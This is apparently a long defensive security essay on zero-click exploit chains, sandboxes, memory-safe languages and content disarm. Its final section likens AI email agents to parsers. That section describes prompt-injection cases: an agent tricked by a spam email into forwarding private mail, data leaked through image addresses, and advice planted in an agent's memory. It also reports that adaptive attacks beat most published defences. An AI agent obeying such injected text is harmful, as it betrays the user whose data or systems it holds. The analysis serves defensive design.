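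The image library also identified the file's format from its contents rather than its name, so a stranger could make an iPhone run any of more than 20 image decoders without a click from the user. NSO's file was really a PDF that used an old compression format for scanned pages, and the decoder for that format had a memory-safety bug.

The GIF process had its own sandbox, which the attackers still had to escape. According to Beer and Groß (2022), the escape involved no memory corruption. The process could send data to a more privileged service that handles the phone's mobile connection. The channel between them was supposed to accept only certain kinds of object, but one entry point accepted nearly any kind, including objects that could carry instructions for the service to run. Beer and Groß argued that whatever a sandboxed process can reach should be "minimal, enumerable and reviewable",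 and that this channel was far too broad for anyone to review.

Apple fixed the decoder bug on 13 September 2021. A week later, iOS 15 moved GIF decoding into BlastDoor, and in October Apple made the old process accept fewer formats on phones still running iOS 14. Apple also restricted the kind of object that had carried the instructions.

NSO's choice of route suggests that BlastDoor was harder to attack than the code beside it, but one attack can't prove this. Citizen Lab had believed that an earlier NSO attack did not work on iOS 14. Groß could not tell whether BlastDoor, another of Apple's changes, or a fix for the bug it used had stopped that attack.

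Zero-click attacks on iMessage continued. In September 2023, a chain of exploits called BLASTPASS could take over iPhones running the latest version of iOS, according to Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025). It used malicious images inside attachments for PassKit, Apple's system for tickets and passes. The bug was in the decoder for WebP, a common image format, and Google also had to fix it in Chrome.

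### The Pixel 9 chain

Google Messages transcribed incoming audio with every decoder on the phone, including Dolby's. Google Project Zero pointed out that a real message is very unlikely to be in a Dolby format, because these formats are mostly for films and television and Android phones cannot record in them. A second process on the Pixel 9 also decoded incoming audio, apparently to make messages searchable.

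The team needed only two bugs to get from an audio message to control of the kernel. One researcher found the Dolby bug in less than two days and another found the driver bug in less than one, though each search followed several weeks of preparation. Turning the Dolby bug into a working attack took about eight person-weeks, and a basic attack on the driver took another three weeks.

The Dolby decoder ran in a sandbox, so the first bug gave an attacker control of very little. But code in the sandbox could reach BigWave, a driver for hardware that speeds up video decoding. A researcher found three bugs in the driver within a couple of hours, and one was enough to take over the kernel, according to a repost of the team's account on thenote.app. Android 10 had removed driver access from Android's own software codecs. But phone makers add Dolby's decoder themselves, and on the Pixel 9 its sandbox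 still had that access, even though an audio decoder has no use for video hardware.

Project Zero also estimated what the phone's other protections had cost them, or would have cost if they had worked:

| Protection | State on the Pixel 9 | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement of the decoder's data in memory | Working | The hardest obstacle, leaving about a 1 in 255 chance per attempt |
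| Access rules for the decoder's process | Working | Slowed the work, but attackers can reuse what they learn |
| System-call filter | Missing | Would have added at least a person-month |
| Random placement of the kernel in memory | Ineffective because of a problem known since 2016 | Would have added about six weeks |
| Compiler checks on memory bounds | Absent from this decoder, present on Apple devices | Would probably have stopped the decoder bug |

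Android's public code included the missing filter, and a Samsung phone the team tested enforced it. The team did not find out why the Pixel 9 lacked it. But the filter would only have delayed the attack, because it has to permit the calls the decoder uses to reach the driver.

Each attempt had a 1 in 255 chance of success, and Google Project Zero found that the decoder restarted about three seconds after a crash. If every failed attempt took only that long, an attacker would succeed after about 13 minutes on average. With BlastDoor's 20-minute waits, the same number of attempts would take about three and a half days. The comparison is rough because the two systems differ in other ways, but it shows how much a restart delay can slow an attack.

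On iPhones and Macs, the compiler had added a check to the same Dolby code. The check stops the decoder when it tries to write outside the memory it has reserved. Project Zero could not exploit the bug there and believes nobody could. The check slows the program somewhat, which may be why other companies don't use it everywhere.

Phone makers were slow to fix the bug. Project Zero reported it to Dolby on 26 June 2025. Samsung was the first Android phone maker to fix it, 139 days later. The Pixel got its fix 54 days after that, when the bug had been public for 82 days. Dolby had told its customers that attackers would need other flaws to exploit the bug. Project Zero considered this misleading because the bug alone was enough to take over the decoder.

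Confidence in the sandbox probably contributed to the delay. Android rated the Dolby bug only Moderate because the decoder ran in a restricted process. It also rated the driver bug Moderate at first, because only certain processes, including the decoder's, could reach the driver. Each bug seemed less urgent because of a barrier that the other bug let an attacker get past. Samsung had rated the Dolby bug Critical, and Android has since changed its rules to rate future bugs of this kind Critical too.

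Project Zero later adapted the Dolby attack to the Pixel 10, which did not have the same driver flaw. The team found another driver that let ordinary software reach the kernel's memory, according to a summary on daily.dev. Google patched that bug within 71 days.

### Safer languages and compilers

The Pixel 9's sandbox could only limit the damage after an attacker had taken over the Dolby decoder, whereas the compiler check on Apple devices appears to have prevented the takeover. Memory-safe languages such as Rust apply similar checks to a whole program. If a line of code would copy a 500-byte caption into a 10-byte space, a Rust program either fails to compile or stops when it reaches that line.

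The most detailed published results come from Android. As Google wrote more of its new Android code in Rust, memory-safety bugs fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). In 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's security bugs for the first time, compared with an industry norm of around 70%, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

Vander Stoep also compared vulnerability rates in the two kinds of code. Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust had one known potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines, while its older C and C++ code had about 1,000 per million. One vulnerability is too few for a reliable estimate, and researchers have had much longer to search the older code. But even if the Rust code contained another 50 undiscovered vulnerabilities, its rate would still be about a hundred times lower.

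The one bug was in CrabbyAVIF, a parser for AVIF images. It was in a marked section of code where Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks. Such sections make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. Google fixed the bug before release. Android's memory allocator, which leaves protected gaps around large blocks of data, would have turned any attack into a crash.

Rust does not seem to have slowed Android's developers down. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

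WhatsApp went further and replaced an existing parser. It could not fix the Stagefright bugs in Android's media library, and many users took months to update their phones. So it adapted its own video library to detect files that broke the format's rules and might trigger bugs in the phone. These checks ran automatically on every download, which made the checking code a possible target too. WhatsApp's owner, Meta (2026), reports that engineers built a Rust version alongside the original and fed both the same files to find differences. The Rust version replaced 160,000 lines of C++ with 90,000 lines, ran faster and used less memory.

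WhatsApp now distributes the Rust library to billions of devices. It has added checks for files disguised as another type and for PDFs with embedded files or scripts. Meta acknowledges that format checks will not stop every attack, and it has not published how many attacks they have stopped. Rust would not have prevented WhatsApp's own mistake in the 2025 attack on iPhone users, which was failing to check whether a message was authorised.

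Rewriting a large parser takes time, and a company may not have the source code. Firefox uses a method that takes less work, RLBox, for several of the libraries it takes from other projects, including those for fonts and spell-checking. The compiler confines each library to its own region of memory within the browser, so a bug there can't overwrite anything else. The browser's developers must also check each value the library returns before using it. This gives much of the benefit of a separate process without the overhead of running one. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has shipped RLBox on all its main platforms since December 2021.

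Browser makers have also started replacing risky parsers. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, now has Rust parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format. Its developers follow a "Rule of 2", which allows code to have at most two of these three properties: it handles untrusted input, is written in a memory-unsafe language, and runs without a sandbox. The rule is easy to apply, but its protection depends heavily on the quality of the sandbox. The decoders attacked in FORCEDENTRY and the Pixel 9 chain would both have passed, since each ran in a sandbox of some kind.

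### What the protections gained

Sandboxes have made these attacks harder. In 2015, one bug in Android's media library could give a stranger access to the camera and microphone. Ten years later, Project Zero needed a second bug to get anything of value, even on a phone with two broken protections. NSO also had to find a separate way out of a sandbox when it built the FORCEDENTRY exploit. This probably puts such attacks beyond most ordinary criminals, but not beyond a company like NSO. Project Zero was surprised by how little work its own exploit chain took.

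Nobody outside the companies can say how many attacks the sandboxes stopped. A failed attempt may leave only a crash, and although iPhones report BlastDoor crashes to Apple, Apple doesn't publish the numbers. The public record mostly covers attacks that worked, so it shows much more about how sandboxes fail than about how often they succeed.

Most of the failures were outside the basic design. Apple left one image parser outside BlastDoor, and Google shipped the Pixel 9 without a filter it had already written. Both companies also gave a sandboxed process access to buggy code it didn't need. The libcue attack on GNOME's indexer also relied on a gap in a sandbox. Companies can prevent many such mistakes by listing every parser that a stranger's file can reach and testing the restrictions before each release, as Project Zero recommended.

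Sandboxes can also stop attacks that safer languages can't, such as the Outlook reminder attack, which misused a feature. Running the reminder code in a process without network access would have stopped it. But a sandbox can only block access the feature doesn't need, and Outlook's designers had deliberately allowed reminder sounds to come from other computers.

A simpler remedy for the Pixel 9, which Project Zero recommended, was for phones to stop using Dolby's decoder and other rarely needed decoders on unopened messages. Hardly anyone would have missed a transcript, and attackers could no longer have used the bug for a zero-click attack through Google Messages.

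## How deferred rendering and content disarm fared in use

Project Zero advised against decoding rare audio formats in messages the user hasn't opened, which is an example of deferred rendering. The hostile file still arrives, but often nobody opens it. Content disarm instead replaces the file with a rebuilt copy.

### Remote images and multimedia messages

A formatted email often contains the addresses of pictures on the sender's server instead of the pictures themselves. The mail program fetches the pictures when it displays the message. From that request, the sender learns that somebody has opened the message, when, and from which internet address. The request also lets the server send a file to the program's picture decoder.

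Since its 2003 version, Outlook has by default blocked email pictures that load from a remote server. Readers see empty boxes until they click to load the pictures. They lose little when the pictures are decorative, but some newsletters and receipts are unreadable without them, so people get used to clicking. In 2013, Gmail began loading pictures automatically. Google's servers fetch the pictures and pass on copies, which hides the reader's IP address, though the sender can often still tell that someone opened the message.

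Blocking pictures in an email does not block other remote content. A PDF attachment can load a picture from an outside server, and Reporters Without Borders' *Securely opening suspicious documents with Dangerzone* warns that this can reveal a journalist's real IP address and location. The 2023 Outlook reminder attack used a remote sound file.

The Stagefright vulnerability led to a similar change on phones. After its disclosure in 2015, security advisers told people to turn off the setting in Android messaging apps that downloaded multimedia messages automatically. With the setting off, the phone showed a notice and fetched the message only when the owner tapped it. Deutsche Telekom stopped delivering multimedia messages automatically and instead sent its customers a text message about each one.

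These measures helped people whose phones were patched months later or never. They did not protect anyone who tapped on a malicious video. Google had stopped automatic decoding of incoming videos, but automatic decoding came back with audio transcription. Deferral is easy to undo by accident, because any new feature that needs the content of a message is a reason to decode it early.

### Protected View in Office

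Word and Excel once ran macros, small programs stored inside a document, as soon as someone opened the file. Posey (2020) remembers a memo from his employer telling staff to be careful with documents from outside the company. Microsoft first stopped macros from running automatically and later added Protected View.

Protected View depends on the Mark of the Web, a tag in which Windows records where a file came from when a browser or Outlook saves it from the internet. Word checks the tag and opens the document as read-only in a sandbox. According to Microsoft's *Set up a safe environment to open files by using Protected View*, which covers Office 2016, the reader can see the document and copy text from it, but can't edit, save or print it, or view digital signature details. Macros, hyperlinks, database connections and ActiveX controls (another kind of embedded program) stay off. Microsoft's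 *What is Protected View?* describes the same arrangement in current versions, where the reader can choose to enable editing.

Word parses the file straight away but defers everything beyond reading. This suits most documents from strangers, because people usually want to know what a document contains before changing it.

Office also opens untagged files in Protected View if they are in certain risky folders or fail a check of their format. But a file skips Protected View if the user has already trusted it, or if it is in a folder the user or company has marked as trusted. Administrators can turn Protected View off for Outlook attachments or for everything from the internet, though Microsoft recommends against this. They can also choose file types that users may read in Protected View but never edit.

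### How often people click through

UW-Stout's *Safe Documents*, a help page from a university in Wisconsin, warns that people "too often" leave Protected View without considering whether the document is safe. To address this, Microsoft offers business customers the feature described on the page, which checks the document against known threats before the user can leave Protected View. The page shows that people were worried about the problem, but it doesn't give a rate for how often it happened.

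Browser warnings give some idea of how often people click through. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a study of more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to real users. People continued past about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings and about a tenth of Firefox's. For warnings about a site's encryption certificate, the figures were 70% in Chrome and a third in Firefox.

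The range of these figures matters more than any one of them. The design of the warnings made a difference, and experience probably did too, because certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites and people learn to ignore them. Protected View also appears mostly on harmless documents, so people are likely to click through it out of habit too, though the rates for websites may not carry over to documents.

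For years, people could turn on a document's macros with one button in a yellow bar. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would remove the button for files from the internet, so users would have to change a file's properties to run its macros. In June 2022, before most users had the change, the security company Proofpoint counted about two-thirds fewer attack campaigns using macro attachments than in October 2021. Attackers seem to have expected the change to work, and many moved to disk images and compressed archives, partly because files inside these did not always inherit the Mark of the Web.

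### File Explorer stops previewing downloads

In 2001, Nimda could infect a computer through the previews in Windows Explorer. Microsoft turned previews off for files from the internet in its updates of 14 October 2025, and File Explorer now shows a warning instead for any file with the Mark of the Web. Microsoft (2025) explained that a previewed file could contain tags pointing to an outside server, and that Windows might then leak a hash of the user's login, as in the Outlook reminder attack. The block also covers files on network drives that Windows treats as part of the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft blocks risky file previews in Windows File Explorer*.

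The warning tells people to open the file if they trust it and its source. That is reasonable advice for a Word document, which opens in Protected View. Other programs may have no similar protection, in which case opening the file is risky too.

Users can restore the preview by unblocking a file in its properties. In *How to bypass*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, TinnyTiny (2025) complained that this didn't work even after a restart. We can't tell from one complaint how many people remove the block, but someone sorting through 50 downloaded invoices would want to, because previews save them from opening each one.

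### Lockdown Mode and WhatsApp's strict settings

Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced with iOS 16 in 2022, blocks most kinds of message attachment and turns off link previews, among other things, without asking the user about each item. It is optional, and Apple intends it for the few people whom governments or spyware companies might target. CPO Magazine described its limits on messaging, FaceTime and connections to other devices as serious.

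The best-known evidence that Lockdown Mode works comes from BLASTPASS, the 2023 iMessage attack that reached Apple's WebP decoder through PassKit attachments. Citizen Lab found the attack while checking the phone of an employee of a Washington-based civil society organisation. According to Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023), both Citizen Lab and Apple's security engineers believed that Lockdown Mode blocked the attack.

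That was a judgement about how the attack worked, and Citizen Lab did not describe an attempt on a phone with Lockdown Mode on. Earlier that year, Citizen Lab's *Triple Threat* (2023) had reported that some targets of another NSO Group attack, PWNYOURHOME, had Lockdown Mode on and for a short time received warnings as the attack was happening. NSO may later have found a way to avoid triggering the warnings, but Citizen Lab had not seen the attack succeed against any device in Lockdown Mode.

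This is good evidence, although it comes from the phones that Citizen Lab happened to examine. It is impressive because Lockdown Mode was not designed with either attack in mind. A patch for the WebP decoder removes one bug, while refusing the attachment stops strangers from reaching that bug or any others in the same code, including ones nobody has found.

WhatsApp (2026) announced a similar option, Strict Account Settings, on 27 January. It blocks attachments and media from anyone outside the user's contacts. MacRumors' *WhatsApp Launches Strict Account Settings for High-Risk Users* (2026) adds that the option turns off link previews and blocks high volumes of messages from unknown accounts. WhatsApp offers it to people such as journalists and public figures, who may need protection from rare and sophisticated attacks.

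Blocking attachments only from people outside the address book is less disruptive than refusing a file type from everyone, but an attacker who takes over a contact's account gets past the block. A rule about attachments wouldn't necessarily have stopped the 2025 attack on WhatsApp users, which arrived through a synchronisation message. A journalist who wants tips from strangers may be unable to use the setting.

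### How content disarm works

People who have to open strangers' files can disarm them first. Suppose a supplier emails a Word document with an order form, a photograph, a macro that adds up the prices, and an embedded spreadsheet. A modern Word file is really a compressed folder, with separate files inside for the text, the photograph, the macro and the spreadsheet. A typical tool would handle it like this:

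1. The tool unpacks the document in a sandbox and lists what it finds. If part of the file breaks the rules of the format, the tool repairs that part or rejects the document.
2. It compares the list with a policy. Paragraphs, tables and pictures are allowed, so they stay. Macros are not, so the tool leaves the macro out without trying to work out whether it is harmful. It can drop the spreadsheet too and keep only the still picture that Word displays in its place, or it can disarm the spreadsheet as a separate file.
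3. It writes a new document from the allowed parts. It decodes the photograph to pixels, saves these as a new picture, and calculates every length again. If the original had declared a 500-byte caption to be 10 bytes long, the copy would give the right length.
4. A separate check confirms that the new document follows the format's rules and contains no macro. The supplier's customer gets the copy, and the original stays in quarantine or goes in the bin.

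Disarm products vary in the details. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from Glasswall, which sells disarm software, describes first repairing the file's structure, then removing active content according to a policy the customer can change.

A disarm tool removes everything except the content it is set to allow, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack, as an antivirus scanner does. This should make disarm much better against new attacks, but it also means the tool removes many harmless things, including the supplier's macro.

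### Flattening pages to pixels

Dangerzone, a free program for journalists, keeps only a document's appearance. In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Making electronic documents safer to work with*, Dangerzone's creator, Micah Lee, compares the process to printing a document and scanning it back in. The program opens the document in a sandbox, converts each page to pixels, passes the pixels out, and makes a new PDF from them. Macros, embedded files and hidden metadata can't survive this because the pixels store only colour.

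The risky step is opening the document. For Office documents, Dangerzone uses LibreOffice, a large program that has had serious bugs. Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot (2024) explain in *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* that they designed Dangerzone on the assumption that a determined attacker will take over LibreOffice. The sandbox then has to contain the attacker.

Before version 0.7.0, that sandbox had no network access, but LibreOffice could still make many kinds of system call to the Linux kernel. A single kernel bug might have let an attacker escape and read the user's personal files. Version 0.7.0 puts gVisor between LibreOffice and the kernel. gVisor is a Google program, written in the memory-safe language Go, that imitates a kernel and handles most of LibreOffice's system calls itself. An attacker now has to break out of gVisor before reaching the real kernel. Google also uses gVisor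 when it scans Gmail attachments for viruses. gVisor makes the design more complicated and slows programs that use files heavily, but Métaireau and colleagues thought the protection was worth these drawbacks.

### The UK's pattern for importing data

Governments face a harder version of the journalist's problem when they bring outside files into a secret network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a standard design for this, which it said was meant to import information from an untrusted source without accidentally importing malware.

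Glasswall summarises the main recommendations. A converter first turns a complex file into a simple format. A checker then verifies the simple version's syntax (whether it is correctly formed) and semantics (whether its contents make sense). The date 2026-13-45 would pass the syntax check but fail the semantic one, because there is no thirteenth month. Finally, the receiving computer should not run active code such as macros.

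An attacker might take over the converter, as with a sandboxed video decoder, but the converter can only pass on simple data, and the checker is small enough for engineers to examine thoroughly. Some systems use a hardware checker, which is harder for hostile data to reprogram. Glasswall says that the NCSC's pattern requires hardware checks, and that Becrypt, a government supplier, needed help because its system could not handle complex documents this way.

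Users rarely want the simple format, though. In the setup Glasswall sells, software on the secure side turns the checked data back into a Word or PDF file and disarms it again before delivery. Oakdoor's *Enabling Secure Browse Down* describes a stricter system that lets people on a secure network view outside content but admits only verified bitmaps (plain grids of pixels).

The NCSC is now phasing the pattern out. By late May 2026 it had issued new guidance with six design principles and promised template designs, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against relying on a single appliance between two networks to eliminate risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the new approach as a series of steps that each add some confidence in the data. Conversion and checking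 fit easily into such a series, so the new approach seems to broaden the old idea more than reject it.

### Tests of disarm tools

Sellers of disarm software make strong claims. In *Government Safely Uploading Data* (2020), Deep Secure promises that documents uploaded by citizens to one public body's website are "100% malware-free". Glasswall reports that a large UK agency imported terabytes of data within days and had "complete confidence" that none of it was malicious. Neither document describes a test that could have shown these claims to be false.

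*On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) reports a small test of ImSan, a tool the researchers wrote to remove extra content from pictures. A polyglot file is valid in two formats at once, such as a picture that also works as another type of file. The extra content can sit after the end of the picture or inside a comment. ImSan loads a picture, writes the image into a new file and drops everything else. It handles 21 picture formats, and it cleaned all of the picture-based polyglots the researchers tried. They were testing their own tool on a narrow problem, and they left commercial products, and ways of getting round them, for later work.

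The security company Include Security audited Dangerzone for 12 days in December 2023, reading the code and testing the sandbox's settings. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone receives favorable audit*, the company found three low risks and no medium, high or critical ones. It also made seven minor observations, one of which was that some of the libraries in the sandbox were out of date. The foundation maintains Dangerzone and requested the audit, but it published the full report. The audit didn't measure how many hostile documents Dangerzone makes safe, and it took place before the program moved to gVisor.

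*Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (2021) examined 39,664 PDFs published by security agencies, looking for leftover metadata. Only 24% had really been cleaned, and 8% had been cleaned to the study's most thorough level. The agencies were trying to avoid leaking information, not to block malware, but they had good reason to clean the files well. "Sanitised" can evidently mean very different things, so a buyer needs to know exactly what a tool removes.

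### What disarm costs, and how attackers can turn it against its users

The disarmed copy of the supplier's order form no longer adds up its prices. Interactive forms often stop working too, and flattening a page always breaks them. Digital signatures fail because a signature covers the exact bytes of the original, and the tool has written new ones. If a signed contract is going to be disarmed, someone therefore has to check the signature on the original first.

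Companies deal with this by making exceptions. OPSWAT, another vendor, suggests that if the accounting department needs spreadsheets with macros, the company should exclude that department's spreadsheets from cleaning. This is practical, but it means spreadsheets sent to the people who make payments aren't cleaned, and criminals already target those people.

A disarm tool is also a parser, and it opens every file that arrives. Everfox, which also sells disarm software, concedes that a complicated checker may contain a flaw that lets an attacker take control of it and move into the network. This has happened with a simpler cleaning tool, ExifTool, which the code-hosting software company GitLab used to strip hidden details from uploaded pictures. ExifTool recognised files by their contents and had a bug in its code for a little-used document format. An outsider could upload a file in that format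 disguised as an ordinary picture and run code on the server with the GitLab service's privileges. GitLab released a fix in April 2021, and attackers later took over servers whose owners hadn't installed it.

The GitLab servers would have been safer without the cleaning step, at least against this attack. Dangerzone and the NCSC's pattern avoid this problem only if the part that reads the original file is well isolated and can pass on nothing but simple data, so disarm still needs a sandbox.

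### What each method depended on

| Method | What had to be true | What it did not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking remote images | The message makes sense without its pictures | Other remote content, and pictures the reader loads |
| Protected View | Windows has labelled the file, and reading needs less power than editing | Unlabelled files, and readers who click through |
| Blocking previews in File Explorer | Windows has labelled the file, and the user can manage without a preview | Harm when the user opens the file |
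| Lockdown Mode and WhatsApp's strict settings | The user can do without some content altogether | Attacks through content that remains allowed |
| Content disarm | The format separates dangerous parts from useful ones | Harmful wording, and bugs in the tool |
| Flattening to pixels | The reader needs only the page's appearance | Anything written on the page |
| The NCSC's pattern | A simple format can carry the content | False or harmful information in a valid form |

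Deferral worked best where people lost little by waiting. It also relied on the person who eventually clicked having information the software lacked, such as whether they were expecting an invoice from this supplier.

Content disarm needs no such person, but it relies on the file format to show which parts can do harm. The file stores macros separately from text, so a tool can remove the macros and keep the text without understanding either. But if the supplier's order form gives a fraudster's bank account, every tool described here will deliver the account number intact.

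## How far an agent reading text resembles a parser reading a file

In the days of text-only email, people forwarded a hoax called Good Times, which warned of disaster for anyone who read a certain message. Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) recall in *Exploit Programming* that experts laughed, because plain text could not take over a mail program. Within a few years, mail programs were running active content, and not opening email from strangers had become serious advice. Plain text can now do harm in a new way, because an agent can act on what it reads.

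### Input as a program

Bratus and several of his co-authors developed language-theoretic security, or LangSec, a research programme that uses formal language theory to explain attacks. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues set out its central idea in December 2011 in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*. The inputs a program accepts form a language with a grammar, even if nobody has written the grammar down. The parser has to recognise that language, accepting valid inputs and rejecting the rest.

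How hard it is to check whether an input is valid depends on the format. A fixed pattern such as "four digits, a hyphen, two digits" needs only a simple procedure that reads from left to right. A format that allows lists inside lists needs a procedure that tracks how deeply the lists are nested. Some formats can describe any computation, and for those no procedure can separate valid from invalid inputs in every case, so computer scientists call the problem undecidable. Programmers write checks anyway, and attackers look for inputs that the checks get wrong.

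On this view, a file that attacks a program is a kind of program. Its instructions are the target's bugs and features, which the attacker combines to make the target do something its designers thought impossible. Sassaman and colleagues therefore treat computing power as a privilege, and advise designers to accept the simplest input language that meets their needs. They even claim that a system whose inputs are hard to parse "cannot in practice be made secure".

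By that standard, an agent that reads incoming email is a terrible design. Its input language is English, plus every other language the model learned in training. The model interpreting that input is enormous and poorly understood, and it may have access to a mailbox and tools. When the agent reads email before anyone asks, no person steps in between when a message arrives and when the model interprets it. Microsoft's malware scanner was set up in much the same way when it ran strangers' scripts.

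The theorems don't apply to email, because they concern languages with exact definitions and nobody has defined which English emails are valid. The engineering advice can still help where developers control both ends of a conversation. *CBCL* (2026), for example, applies LangSec to messages between agents by restricting the language the agents use, but strangers who write emails won't keep to a restricted language.

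### The confused deputy

LangSec explains how hostile input gets control of a program, and an older idea explains why the result can be so harmful even when the program has no bug. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record statistics there, and that directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

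The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to express which authority it was using. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, since there would always be other sensitive files and some unusual names would be legitimate. When Hardy last wrote down the system's rules for opening a file, they contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

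His solution was the capability, a kind of key that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a key to an output file, but could give it a key to the billing file only if they had one, so the compiler would never need to judge whether a request was proper.

An email agent is in a similar position to the compiler, because a stranger who can't open the user's mailbox can write to an agent that can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

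Capabilities would help an agent, but less than they helped Hardy's compiler. A developer could give a background run a key for reading new mail but not one for sending it. If the agent also needs to send mail, the model decides when to use the sending key, and the email it is reading can influence that decision. Programmers could rewrite the compiler to keep its two authorities separate, but David C doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model, so he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy."

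Unrequested reading makes the confusion worse in one respect. When a user asks an agent to send Anna the agenda, software can compare the agent's actions with that request, and an email to anyone else looks suspicious. A background prompt to look for anything urgent gives the software much less to compare those actions with, and the most specific request in the context window may then be one in a stranger's email.

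### Three rules about combinations

Security engineers often deal with this kind of risk by forbidding certain combinations. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, in *Chromium Docs*, bans combining untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and high privilege. The rule dates from 2019, according to Willison (2025). It makes exceptions for input with a very simple grammar and for input that provably comes from a trusted company.

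The rule addresses memory-safety bugs and does little about the danger that untrusted text will control what a model outputs. Under Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, a model that decodes untrusted pictures or audio needs a sandbox or a separate, sandboxed decoder. Splitting plain text into tokens doesn't count as complex processing, so reading a text email raises little concern about memory safety. But the guidelines also tell developers to assume that anyone who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output, and forbid them from relying on a model to sanitise data.

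In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns that data can be stolen when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Loading a picture from a web address counts as outside communication, because the agent can put stolen information in the address. A link that the user clicks can send information out in the same way.

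Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) draws on both. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise it. Meta's example is an email bot that a spam message tricks into forwarding private mail. The developer could let the bot read mail only from trusted senders (removing A), deny it access to real data (removing B), or make it ask before emailing anyone except trusted recipients (restricting C).

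| Rule | Main harm it addresses | What automatic reading adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium's Rule of 2 | Takeover through a memory-safety bug | Strangers' files reach decoders before anyone opens them |
| Willison's lethal trifecta | Theft of private data | Strangers' text reaches the model, often beside private mail |
| Meta's Agents Rule of Two | The most serious results of prompt injection | Strangers' text reaches the model when nobody may be there to approve its actions |

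Automatic reading supplies the untrusted input in all three rules. For an inbox agent, it often supplies the private data too, because a mailbox contains both. The developer can then use only two of Meta's options, which are to let the agent read only mail from trusted senders or to limit what it can do. The first defeats much of the purpose of sorting an inbox.

Meta counts properties per session, so it also matters which session does the reading. By default, OpenClaw runs checks in the main conversation, where an email read overnight could count as untrusted input all the next day. Using a fresh session for each check avoids this. Meta's other safeguard, supervision, is hard to provide in the background, where the company concedes that human approval can be "disruptive or ineffective".

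Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because it covers harmful actions as well as theft. Posting as simonw, he then objected that Meta's diagram had labelled the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change things as safe, although an agent can do damage without seeing any private data. For example, an agent could do so if it reads public bug reports and can edit public code.

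Memory creates another difficulty when, as in Zhang and colleagues' example, an agent saves an email's recommendation in one session and acts on it in another. The first session has only A and B if saving a note doesn't count as changing something, and the second has only B and C if the agent's own notes count as trusted. Each session then follows the rule, yet the agent still acts on a stranger's advice. Meta tells developers to break the whole path from A to C, which suggests treating the note as untrusted, but the software can do that only if it records where the note came from.

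### Where the comparison breaks down

A parser and an agent differ mainly in what it takes to repair them. When a parser copies a 500-byte caption into a 10-byte space, programmers can find the faulty line and fix it, and files that relied on the mistake stop working as attacks. For SQL injection, an attack in which a website's visitors hide database commands in their input, Sassaman and colleagues recommend defining a small, safe part of the database language for each application and building a parser that accepts nothing else.

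Nobody can define the safe part of English in this way, because whether a sentence is an attack can depend on who sends it. "Please send me the signed contract" is a routine request from a customer but attempted theft from a competitor. Attackers can also reword a request endlessly to get past filters that look for suspicious phrases, as David C points out. According to Willison's summary of the study *The Attacker Moves Second*, attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time. The original reports gave attack success rates near zero for most of those defences.

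Some software attacks misuse features that work as designed rather than bugs with a clean fix. BubbleBoy, the Metafile pictures and the Outlook reminder all did this, and Microsoft had to remove or restrict the features. Hardly anyone missed the Metafile print command, but the corresponding feature of a language model is that it follows written instructions, which is also what makes it useful.

An attacker can exploit a parser without running foreign code, just as with an agent, although people also contrast the two on this point. A hijacked agent sends stolen files with the same mail tool it uses for everything else, so a scanner looking for malicious programs finds nothing. Bratus and colleagues show that software attackers stopped needing foreign code long ago. By 1997, an attacker who had corrupted a program's memory could make it call functions already in its own libraries, and later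 attacks chained together many fragments of existing code.

Attacking an agent takes less work than attacking a parser. Even Project Zero's experts needed weeks to turn the Dolby bug into a working attack. An agent's tools come with descriptions in ordinary language, and the model works out how to combine the tools. An attacker may have to try several wordings, but doesn't need to understand how the software uses memory.

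Sandboxing works only partly for agents. A video decoder still works when a sandbox blocks it from the user's contacts, but an email assistant is useless if it can't see email. A sandboxed picture decoder also outputs only a grid of pixels. To restrict an email assistant in the same way, a developer would need an output too simple to carry the sender's message, such as an urgency score from 1 to 5. An attacker who controlled the model could then choose only the score. A written summary would not be simple enough, because it can repeat a false claim or pass an instruction to the next model.

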